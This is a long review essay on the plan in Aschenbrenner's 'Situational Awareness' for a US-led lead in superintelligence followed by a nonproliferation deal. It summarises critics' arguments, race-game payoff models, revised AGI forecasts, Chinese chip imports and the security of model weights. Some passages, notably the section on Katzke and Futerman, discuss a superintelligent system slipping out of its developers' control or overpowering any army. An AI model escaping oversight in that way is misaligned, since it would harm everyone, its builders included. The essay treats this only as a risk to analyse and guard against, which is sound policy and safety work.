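# How rationalists and forecasters judged the nonproliferation plan in "Situational Awareness"

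## What the essay proposed and who reviewed it

Situational Awareness is a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. He had worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him that spring for leaking information, an accusation he rejects. Much of the series is about technology, including how fast AI is improving and how much electricity the next data centres will need. One chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", proposes a foreign policy based on these forecasts. It argues that a coalition led by the United States should reach superintelligence well before China does, and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on who else may have it.

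Within weeks the plan had drawn long replies on LessWrong, the EA Forum and the newsletter platform Substack. LessWrong is the main discussion site of the rationalists, a loose community that has argued about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, and the EA Forum is its counterpart in the effective altruism movement. Several of the reviewers already thought that machines might soon outthink people, but they disagreed with Aschenbrenner about what a government should do if that is true.

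Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher. *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), a look back at the essay in the Substack newsletter AGI Friday, explains that this definition does not require physical skills. A company with such a system could run millions of copies of it to develop better AI. Aschenbrenner expects this "intelligence explosion" to take a few years at most to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

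### The plan

The plan begins with security at the American AI companies. The most valuable thing a spy could steal is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. Training methods are the next most valuable. Aschenbrenner expected the companies to leak the main breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months unless they tightened their security. He also wanted the big data centres to be in the United States and the companies to work with the military and the intelligence agencies. He predicted that the US government would eventually absorb the leading AI companies into an effort under its direction, which he called the Project.

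Security protects the lead, the time by which one side's most capable AI is ahead of its rival's. Aschenbrenner wants the US to lead by about two years. He thinks that with only two months, the US would race through the intelligence explosion without stopping for anything, for fear that China was doing the same, and that even a narrow win would probably be pyrrhic. With two years, the US could "cash in" part of its lead on alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. For example, he suggests delaying for six months in the middle of the explosion or giving a large fraction of the computing power to alignment research.

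The US would make China an offer only once it was clearly going to win. Aschenbrenner reasons that Chinese leaders would then see that they had no better option, and that the US would want to offer terms because a cornered rival might try sabotage or a last-ditch attack. Under the deal, the US would guarantee noninterference in its adversaries' affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the adversaries would accept safety norms and a nonproliferation regime, meaning enforced rules to stop more states and groups from obtaining superintelligence or the weapons it makes possible. He has North Korea in mind as much as China. North Korea already runs an offensive bioweapons programme, and he supposes that it is held back by a shortage of top scientists, which millions of artificial researchers would end.

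Aschenbrenner describes the offer in three sentences of this chapter and its precedent in one. In that precedent, the US offered help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for an international nonproliferation regime backed by American military power. He calls this the only path that anyone has shown to work.

The history behind that sentence runs from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries civilian nuclear help, to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to admit inspectors. They kept the right to nuclear power and were promised help with it. The US also used its power to reassure and pressure allies. Its pledge to defend West Germany and Japan made it easier for them to forgo a bomb, and in the 1970s it pushed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes.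 These efforts worked fairly well. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American officials feared in the early 1960s.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and kept its arsenal while helping to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China tested one in 1964, and the treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. The treaty therefore restrained third countries while America's chief rivals stayed armed. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China, now the chief rival, would be among the states that go without superintelligence.

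### What has to be true for the plan to make sense

Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on his belief that superintelligence would confer a decisive military and economic advantage, large enough to overpower any rival. He compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, when the US-led coalition was perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. In a ground war that lasted 100 hours, the coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that if superintelligent researchers compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years would create a similar gap. He adds that in a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of months might be enough, perhaps through hacking alone.

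He extends this to nuclear-armed rivals. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and disable missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each warhead. He supports this with imagined technologies and one recent case, the interception of nearly all of some 300 missiles that Iran fired at Israel. The blogger Sam Harsimony called the idea of disabling nuclear arsenals in time a pipe dream and doubted that a few years would be long enough to build the necessary hardware. Zvi Mowshowitz, the essay's most thorough reviewer, sided with Aschenbrenner and gave a 90% chance that a few months' lead would be enough, given real superintelligence.

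The argument for hurrying also depends on China being a serious contender, and Aschenbrenner sees two ways it could be one. The first is to outbuild the US. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he judged Huawei's version only two to three times worse for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip. The largest training cluster he foresees would cost a trillion dollars and need 100 gigawatts of power, and China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the US has in total. The second way is theft. He thought Western companies' better algorithms might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that someone could pass on the key details in an hour-long phone call.

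The plan also assumes that no treaty could work earlier. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of one "fanciful" because it would be too tempting to break the agreement secretly or suddenly in order to pull ahead, which is known as breakout.

### The reviewers

Mowshowitz writes a long-running Substack newsletter on AI and cross-posts it to LessWrong. In his June 2024 review, he split the essay into about forty claims and gave a probability for most of them. He sent Aschenbrenner a draft, and after some discussion found that their positions were closer than he had realised. He strongly agreed with Aschenbrenner about security and mostly agreed about electricity. They disagreed mainly about alignment, which Mowshowitz thought was much harder, and about the alternatives to the plan, which he thought were less hopeless.

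In the exchange, Aschenbrenner also clarified his proposal, confirming a position that starts from how people build and use superintelligence. In his view, superintelligence is coming in any case, and a close race or a rival's getting there first would almost certainly end badly. He argued that only a government takeover of the American effort, at least a soft one, can prevent a close race. Government-grade security would then preserve America's lead, which would give it time for safety and a strong negotiating position. He told Mowshowitz that he did not hold the cruder view that readers can easily take from the essay: the race to superintelligence is all that matters, it is inevitable, America might lose it, and trying to win will not doom everyone, so America should do everything in its power to win.

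On the crude reading, America races to win, while on the confirmed reading a close race is itself the disaster and America needs its lead to prevent one. The passages on the pyrrhic victory and on cashing in the lead support the confirmed reading. But the essay also contains the sentence "the United States must win", and one chapter opens with the survival of the free world at stake, so the cruder reading has some basis in the text. Mowshowitz accepted most steps of the confirmed version, with reservations. He said he did not know whether nationalisation was the only way to avoid a race, which he thought was the real question. He was unconvinced by the plan as a whole but admitted that better ones were hard to find.

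Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In a June 2024 reply on LessWrong, he praised Aschenbrenner for his candour about how near and dangerous the technology was, and agreed that AI companies needed far better security. But he called for the opposite policy, an international alliance to prohibit AI smarter than humans until the science is radically different.

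Gideon Futerman wrote the most hostile of the reviews, on the EA Forum in July 2024. He objected to securitisation, which in international relations means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures become acceptable. Richard Hanania, a political commentator with a Substack newsletter, is not part of the rationalist community and came to the essay from arguments about American foreign policy. Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter *Am I Stronger Yet?* on Substack, is a software entrepreneur whose start-up became Google Docs. He thought that anyone who accepted Aschenbrenner's premises should largely accept the conclusion. He did not accept the dates himself, and he stressed how hard alignment would be on such a schedule.

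Peter McCluskey, an investor and longtime LessWrong contributor, was among the more sympathetic reviewers. He judged Aschenbrenner overconfident but well over half right, and thought there was at least an even chance of something like a Manhattan Project for AI. The essay led him to raise his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from 12% to 15%, mostly because he now thought a close arms race was more likely.

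He also looked for evidence of the Chinese build-up, which few other reviewers attempted. He found a forecast of 3.54% annual growth in Chinese data-centre construction and saw no sign of a boom in the share prices of two Chinese data-centre companies, GDS and VNET. He guessed that even with twice as many data centres, China would run them at less than half the speed of American ones, because it had little access to the best Nvidia chips or to the Dutch firm ASML's chipmaking machines. He concluded that China would probably not catch up in computing power by 2028 unless American regulation held the US back, though he allowed that Beijing might be keeping serious plans secret.

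McCluskey's hardest question about the plan was where its two-year lead would come from. Aschenbrenner expects good security to arrive too late to protect the most important algorithms, and he expects America's hardware advantage to fade. He also thinks there is a real possibility that, in the same few years, China will invade Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips the US depends on. Together, these views point to a close race, the situation he most wants to avoid. McCluskey also could not find good evidence that the US would be more cautious than China.

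### Is AGI coming that soon?

Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", based on trends in computing power and algorithms. Mowshowitz noted that most of the plan depends on this part of the argument, but added that AGI arriving in 2029 instead would change little. He was 85% confident that these trends would continue for a while, but only about 50% confident, a number he held lightly, that they would translate into abilities roughly as Aschenbrenner expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, objected more sharply that nobody knew where on the graph AI would match human researchers, so extending a straight line could not show when that would happen.

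People soon began to forecast and bet on the essay's claims. On 31 August 2024, Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, opened *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of seven questions that runs until January 2030. The site offered no prize money and attached a notice that the series did not imply endorsement of Aschenbrenner's essay. By mid-2026, Metaculus listed four questions in the series.

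Mowshowitz set up his own market on Manifold, where people bet with play money. *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* pays out if the public learns by 24 December 2027 that someone has built an AI roughly like the essay's "drop-in remote worker", which can join a company and do a remote employee's job. A system that its maker uses only internally counts. The price was 33% when Mowshowitz wrote his review and 61% in December 2024. In the autumn of 2025, however, *Retrospective Book Review* described its writer's gut feeling that such workers would not arrive on Aschenbrenner's schedule, but acknowledged that the writer's gut had already been wrong about AI several times.

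The forecast dates moved sharply earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", revises its estimates every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so capable that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

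*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all the contributors expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means a system so useful that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than lose it. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029.

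Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Under their own most aggressive model, the chance of a figure that high by November 2026 had been less than 4%. METR's range for the total speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and the forecasters acknowledged that they published in a hurry. But their simpler extrapolations, several of which leave out any further acceleration, also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

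None of these milestones exactly matches the Manifold question. The closest is what the group calls top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. Contributors' estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. A drop-in worker is easier to achieve, so on their view it should be at least as likely. In 2024 the market price implied a one-in-three chance of a drop-in worker by the question's date, and the chance now looks about even or better.

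The essay's political predictions have fared worse than its technical ones. Aschenbrenner expected the Project to be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. In December 2024, a Manifold market on a government effort of that kind, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, stood at 40%. When Dubach (2026) checked the essay's predictions in May 2026, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of the technical ones were holding up, but the AI companies had not merged, no coordinated coalition of democracies existed, and the US had loosened its export controls. Some of the deadlines have not yet passed, but if Lifland and colleagues are right, the US has about a year left to secure the laboratories and build the lead. They would use that year to pause or slow frontier development and then seek an international agreement, a course Aschenbrenner had dismissed as fanciful.

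## Is a race inevitable, and would winning it buy safety?

Aschenbrenner thinks no early treaty would hold in a tight race, at least in the period around the arrival of superintelligence. He expects that by the time Washington and Beijing take AI seriously enough to fear it, they will also see that it decides which of them is the stronger power. If a country that falls a few months behind may never catch up, each government has good reason to break an agreement and to worry that the other will break it first. He asks how the climate treaties have gone, since he considers climate a dramatically easier problem.

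Situational Awareness argues more fully in a footnote that the substantial US and Soviet nuclear arms cuts of the 1980s were stable because thousands of weapons remained. Neither side could gain much from a crash programme to build more, because the other could still destroy it, and a rogue state with a few bombs could not overpower either of them. Disarmament to very low levels would have been less stable, because in a world with no nuclear weapons, a country that secretly built some could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks arms limits are also unstable when technology is changing rapidly, and he cites the limits that followed the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty. A treaty on superintelligence would face both problems, since nobody has superintelligence yet and the technology changes every few months.

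Much depends on whether a country could cheat without its rivals noticing. Aschenbrenner himself forecast that the largest training cluster would draw 100 gigawatts, which would be hard to hide. Mowshowitz made a similar point about the size and cost of the computing power, and gave at least a 50% chance that an agreement could, in theory, deal with breakout. He was more pessimistic about practice, where he thought it 60% likely that no good deal was available, and 80% once he allowed for the need for two willing parties and for America's habit of sabotaging good offers. A country with enough commercial data centres could also break out openly by switching them to training, which would leave its rivals only months to respond.

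### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

Mowshowitz agrees that a few months' lead would probably be decisive, but he doesn't think a race has to follow. He sees a race as a choice, and thinks officials who believe they cannot avoid one will behave in ways that start it. He attributes the disagreement partly to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. He thinks much of the essay relies on causal decision theory, and that an alternative, functional decision theory, leaves more room for cooperation.

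Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race or hold back, without seeing what the other decides. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Under causal decision theory, each country treats its rival's choice as something it cannot affect. Racing then scores higher whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 point each. Under functional decision theory, a country treats its reasoning as a procedure that its rival may also be running, and picks the answer that works out best if both reach it. Two countries running exactly the same procedure must choose alike, so they hold back and get 3 points each rather than 1.

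The American and Chinese governments are not copies of each other. If the rival makes the same choice with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only when *q* is above two-thirds. That is a high threshold for two governments whose decisions come from many officials with different information, under leaders who change. The match also has to come from similar reasoning rather than coincidence, and neither government can inspect the other's reasoning.

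Governments ordinarily have a reason to cooperate because they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating later. Aschenbrenner answers that if one successful breakout wins everything, the other governments won't get a chance to punish it.

The simpler part of Mowshowitz's objection, that what Americans say and build affects what China does, doesn't depend on any special decision theory. Sam Harsimony, the blogger who doubted that superintelligence could disable nuclear arsenals, also warned that talk of a race could bring one about, and added that competent Chinese officials would read the essay. Richard Ngo, who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought a reckless race was much less inevitable than the essay implied, because frightened leaders might come to feel they faced the same danger.

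Mowshowitz conceded that a race was reasonably likely to be unavoidable if superintelligence came soon, given the actual governments and companies involved. That concession matters more now because forecasters have moved their dates earlier during 2026.

### Futerman's history of securitisation

For historical evidence, *Against Aschenbrenner* (Futerman, 2024) relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis by the late Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to have a threat treated as a danger to all humanity. Their subjects included the international control of atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that these attempts failed when the great powers came to see the issue mainly as one of national survival. In the 1940s, for example, they feared losing a nuclear arms race more than they feared the weapons themselves. When the attempts were more successful, as with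 the ozone hole, governments managed some mutual restraint.

Futerman then counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and 6 of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly meant the danger of AI to the human species, while three described the race with China. The counts are a fair measure of the essay's emphasis but a poor guide to Aschenbrenner's policy, since he also wants to slow down for safety at critical moments.

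The history is more important, and Stephen Clare made the best criticism of it in the comments. He thought Futerman had treated it as a choice between narratives and neglected incentives. States may have described nuclear weapons as a matter of national survival because they had strong reasons to compete. If so, a different narrative would have changed little. They had no such military reason to keep damaging the ozone layer. Clare also pointed out that Aschenbrenner does discuss a treaty and gives a reason for rejecting it. Futerman admitted that he had missed that paragraph but still thought the argument needed a much better defence. Clare himself considered Aschenbrenner far too dismissive of cooperation.

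Other readers accepted only half of the argument. Seth Herd agreed that Aschenbrenner had not properly considered treating AI as a threat to everyone, but still thought, with great uncertainty, that Aschenbrenner was more likely to be right about what to do. A LessWrong commenter finished the piece without understanding why its alternative was feasible for AI. That complaint seems reasonable, because Sears's cases are some evidence that a national-security framing does harm, but much weaker evidence that the US and China could agree on a different one in the next year or two. Aschenbrenner himself uses one of the partial successes, nuclear nonproliferation, as a precedent, and he credits American military power for it.

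### Would China follow America's example?

Hanania thinks the essay could backfire because China tends to take its priorities from the West. Communism came from the West, China later opened its economy along lines that European and American experts had suggested, and Western alarm about population growth inspired the one-child policy.

Hanania's main example is gene editing. Some American enthusiasts predicted that China, without Christian scruples, would race to breed cleverer children. But when He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited baby, Western ethicists were outraged and China sent him to prison for three years. China also treats surrogacy as a crime in practice, while Americans can hire surrogates and select embryos freely. Hanania explains this with a distinction from political science between a "logic of consequences", in which officials work out what would make their country powerful,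 and a "logic of appropriateness", in which they look at what their peers are doing. He thinks the second describes most governments better, including America's.

When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether the essay might alert China, he acknowledged the tradeoff and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it. Hanania replied that the danger is American policymakers coming to treat AI as a national-security matter, because China will then copy them whether or not anyone in Beijing has read the essay. He would rather the labs tightened their security quietly.

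Gene editing is an imperfect parallel, since edited babies would take decades to make a country stronger and nobody claimed that a few months would be decisive. Hanania's fear has also been partly tested. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which is about as clear a signal as he could have feared. Two years later, Beijing is holding back imports of American AI chips that its own companies want. But Congress has not set up such a programme, so China has had mostly American talk to imitate.

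### What would a lead be worth?

If the race happens anyway and the US gets its two-year lead, whether that makes AI safer depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner treats alignment as a difficult engineering problem that more time and more automated researchers can probably solve. Mowshowitz gave about a 20% chance that this description is right. He thinks people have to solve alignment on the first try, and that prohibitions won't be enough to control a much more intelligent system.

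Still, he thought a lead would help. He put the chance of solving alignment at about 40% with several years of margin, very large resources and the right attitude, and at about 10% with little time and no solution already in hand. These numbers were tentative, and he warned readers that his estimates would contradict one another. He also gave about a 75% chance that things would go well after a full solution if people could consult contained superintelligent systems about what to do next. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 30% chance of a good outcome with the lead and 7 or 8% without it.

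On these figures the lead helps a lot, but the plan still fails more often than not. Mowshowitz would have been thrilled with a 90% chance and said he would settle for substantially less, since all the options looked bad to him. But he pointed out that the strategy helps only under narrow conditions. If alignment turns out not to need extra time at the end, the US has forced a dangerous race for nothing, and if it needs much more than a year or two, everyone loses anyway.

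The US must also use the lead, which requires its leaders to know they are ahead, recognise which system is dangerous and stop in time. If they have only an even chance of doing all this, Mowshowitz's 40% falls to 25%.

Futerman doubted that officials who had just spent enormous sums because they thought national survival was at stake would agree to stop for six months. He recalled that the Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb effort had failed, and that during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. People in a security establishment can easily believe they are in a close race when they are well ahead. Mowshowitz was similarly worried, giving at least a 70% chance that both governments would be reckless if the contest looked at all close, or about 50% if America could wait to see how China behaved.

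This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the argument that would persuade a government to build a lead would also discourage it from using that lead to pause. He could reply that a government in control of the whole American effort could at least stop, whereas several competing companies may not be able to. That is true, but the government might still decide not to.

Bensinger thinks any US lead would be far too small, even if the US used it well. He said that controllable superintelligence might be a realistic prospect if the technology were 50 or 150 years away and the field fundamentally knew what it was doing, but not when it is 5 or 15 years away. In his replies on the EA Forum, he compared the plan to asking a large bureaucracy to open a thirty-digit combination lock within a few years, when opening it requires inventing new scientific fields. He argued that governments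 are much better at banning things than at tasks like this, so he prefers an international prohibition.

A commenter answered that getting everyone to agree on the danger is also a wildly improbable first step, and that even a small breakdown in the will to enforce a ban could be catastrophic. The ban looks riskier to someone who puts the chance of doom at 5%, while Aschenbrenner's plan looks riskier to someone who puts it at 90%. The commenter didn't expect the two sides to agree soon.

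### Katzke and Futerman on a self-defeating race

Katzke and Futerman (2024) developed this criticism more carefully in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then argue that a race would defeat its own purpose.

The winner's advantage is decisive only if abilities improve very suddenly, because otherwise rivals would keep up or interfere. But a sudden jump also leaves researchers the least time to work out how to control the system. If the system could overpower any army on Earth, losing control of it would be as bad for the country that built it as losing the race. Even if the system stays under control, the company, project leader or part of the security services directing it would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens. That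 would make a coup much easier, so a race could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

They also think the safety margin could be dangerous, because a nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose might attack first. A rival that thinks it can still win has less reason to attack, but then the race is close and the leader has no safety margin.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. This differs from the earlier example, in which racing was better whatever the rival did. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, because it has probably brought on a war or lost control, and its rival gets 0.

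With those numbers, holding back is the better bet whenever a country sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too, so inspections could be far from perfect. But this result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, the threshold would rise to one in two. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better and Aschenbrenner's argument would hold in full. Whether an early agreement is stable therefore depends on how dangerous each government believes victory would be, and so in large part on how hard it thinks alignment is. A leader who accepted Mowshowitz's 10% would want the agreement, but one who shared Aschenbrenner's optimism might not.

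Katzke and Futerman give an example that seems to weaken their own conclusion. In it, the US sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not. If the US considers both outcomes equally terrible, it will build. An agreement would have to bring the 20% below 10%, a more demanding test than one in nine. They think that satellites, auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide enough confidence, because the largest data centres are easy to see. They acknowledge that this would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

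### Is China racing?

All this assumes that China's leaders see superintelligence as Aschenbrenner does, an assumption people could begin to check by 2026. He admitted that they might be incompetent, or might stifle AI because they saw it as a threat to the Party, but thought the US should plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

In March 2026 Jamie Harris posted a review of the essay's predictions on the EA Forum. Harris supplied the prompts and the framing, Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised it in two rounds. The clearest miss it found was AI revenue. Aschenbrenner had expected a leading company to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure so far was $60 billion. One reader replied that missing by less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially with months still to go. The first version said little about China, and Harris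 added a section after a commenter pointed out that the rivalry with China was central to the essay.

That commenter saw no arms race, arguing that China had no frontier laboratories and no competitive chip, and had not mounted a state cyberattack to steal model weights. Harris posted Claude's reply, which called this too strong. Claude wrote that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had made real advances in model design, and that the American and Chinese governments both describe AI as a strategic contest and both stayed out of a February 2026 declaration on responsible military AI. It added that an American court had convicted the engineer Linwei Ding of stealing Google's chip secrets, and that smugglers had moved $2.5 billion worth of chips.

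Another commenter took a middle position that fits the evidence better. They thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, but saw little sign of a state push to build the largest possible models. Chinese funding seemed tiny to them compared with America's, and state support for AI and semiconductors did not look very large. This was an impression formed without full figures, so the claim about state spending deserves less weight than what has since happened with chips.

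The chip is Nvidia's H200, which the US now allows Chinese companies to buy under licence. In July 2026, the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Beijing was admitting them case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong. Chinese technology companies wanted them,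 but Beijing was reluctant to depend more on American technology.

A government that thought a few months would decide the future of the world would surely let those chips in. Beijing seems to care more about building its own chip industry, which makes sense if it expects a contest lasting many years. The import figures are incomplete, since Chinese companies can use chips in other countries and a secret programme might not show up in the data. But they are evidence against the idea that China is already making the all-out effort Aschenbrenner told Americans to expect.

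If so, the US has more freedom than he supposed. Hanania pointed out that if alignment is hard and China is not paying attention, America can slow down by itself, without a treaty. But Chinese companies have stayed close without a crash programme. Another commenter on Harris's post, who keeps a scorecard of the essay's predictions, put the best models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team about three to six months behind the frontier. The six-month pause that Aschenbrenner suggested would use up all of that lead.

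## Can the model weights be kept from rivals?

Aschenbrenner's two-year lead is useful only if China cannot copy the model weights. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of Situational Awareness, he worries most that China will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher on the eve of the intelligence explosion. Even if China had been far behind, it could then run its own copies and start its own explosion. It might finish first, since he expects Beijing to take fewer precautions. America would be in the close race that he wants the lead to prevent.

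The theft might not erase the whole lead. China would still need enough chips to run many copies of the stolen AI researcher, and Mowshowitz pointed out that a thief lacks the experience a team gains from building a model. But Aschenbrenner thinks China may outbuild America, and any remaining lead might be too short to use.

Secrecy also matters more as AI speeds up research. Suppose Chinese developers are five months behind, and AI makes research at the leading American company 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimated for Anthropic in November 2026. If Chinese research continued at its old pace, the American company would be 13.4 months ahead after a year, measured in months of progress at that old pace (the original 5, plus 0.7 for each of 12 months). Chinese researchers use AI too, so the gap would grow more slowly. But a copy of the American system would let China catch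 up and do research at the same faster pace.

### Weights, ideas and outputs

An American company can lose its advantage if rivals obtain its model's weights, the company's ideas or the model's answers, and the same security measures do not protect all three.

Model weights are a file, so a company can keep them in a few places, limit who has access and monitor what leaves the building. Good enough security could therefore keep rivals from getting them, though people disagree about whether anyone can achieve security that good against a determined state.

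Ideas are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, explains that a company's know-how is spread across its code, documents, conversations and employees' heads, and that a brief chat can give some of it away. Aschenbrenner thought such leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive. He complained that American export controls made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies, at great cost to American investors, while the AI companies let equally valuable methods leak. But he thought the companies could keep their secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people at each one need the details of a given breakthrough, and trading firms such as Jane Street protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour.

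The third leak is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The developer needs a large number of those answers, but not the better model's weights or an explanation of how it works. Any company that sells access to its model therefore sells what a distiller needs. The company can refuse customers it suspects, but it can't prevent distillation entirely without withdrawing the product. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, so if a company kept its automated researcher to itself, the main danger would be theft.

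### Agreement on the problem, doubts about the remedy

Mowshowitz and Bensinger disagreed with Aschenbrenner about much else but shared his alarm about security. Mowshowitz was 95% confident that the laboratories' defences were inadequate against states, and most of the remaining 5% was for the possibility that they were secretly good. He thought there was an 85% chance that the government would have to help improve security and a 95% chance that it would have to insist on it.

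But Mowshowitz gave only a 45% chance that the secret methods of 2024 would be important for building later systems, and he was even less confident in this number than in his others. At least one of those methods soon became important. Aschenbrenner had predicted that models would improve greatly if they could work on a problem for much longer before answering, and OpenAI released such a model, o1, later that year. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Dubach takes R1 as evidence that methods spread through published papers and reverse engineering. So the essay was right that important ideas were at stake, but better security might have delayed their spread by only a few months.

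Other readers doubted that secrecy could work or that it would help. A LessWrong commenter argued that China would hear of any large American project immediately, because the leading researchers are too well known to disappear to New Mexico for three years. That is probably true, but the plan could still work if China knew about the project. Aschenbrenner needs to keep the weights from China, and he wants Chinese leaders to know they are losing before America makes its offer.

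The Manhattan Project is a more worrying precedent. Aschenbrenner recalls that physicists began keeping their fission results secret in 1940, just in time to deny them to Germany. But Soviet spies inside the project later obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. Most of them acted out of conviction, and the project needed scientists too badly to be selective in hiring.

Greg Colbourn, who wanted a treaty between the US and China, argued that if nobody can control superintelligence, it makes no difference whether a leak cuts the time for safety work from twelve months to one or two, because everyone dies either way. This is a good objection to relying on a lead, but a weaker one to security, because a ban on superintelligence would also be hard to enforce if anyone could steal an advanced model and continue developing it.

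In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman accepted that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of weights would be useful, but said governments could achieve both through normal politics, without treating AI as a matter of national survival. Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, also called some of the security proposals "low hanging fruit". This seems right for the first steps, and Aschenbrenner himself thought the companies could manage ordinary precautions alone. But to resist an all-out Chinese effort, he wanted staff to work in secure government-style facilities under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave and the threat of prison for leaks. A legislature seems unlikely to impose that on a commercial industry without calling it national security.

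### How much security is enough?

The standard reference in 2024 was a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the RAND report covers 38 kinds of attack, by attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. It sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL5 could probably stop most of the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable intelligence agencies. Such an operation might involve a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A LessWrong commenter thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in daily use against that for two years, the lead Aschenbrenner wants.

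Experts disagreed widely about how much security would be enough. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), a LessWrong post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the top agencies. According to the post, the leading companies were at least several years from even a reduced version of SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Aschenbrenner cited a security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme on security, China could probably still take the weights if it made doing so its first priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance below 10%.

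The companies have improved their security somewhat, from a low starting point. In 2024 Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, and Aschenbrenner thought it might have the best security of these companies. By 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed protection of the weights as a common element of twelve companies' policies. Anthropic said it had put in place a standard that protects against most attackers, but *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, points out that the standard doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target the company.

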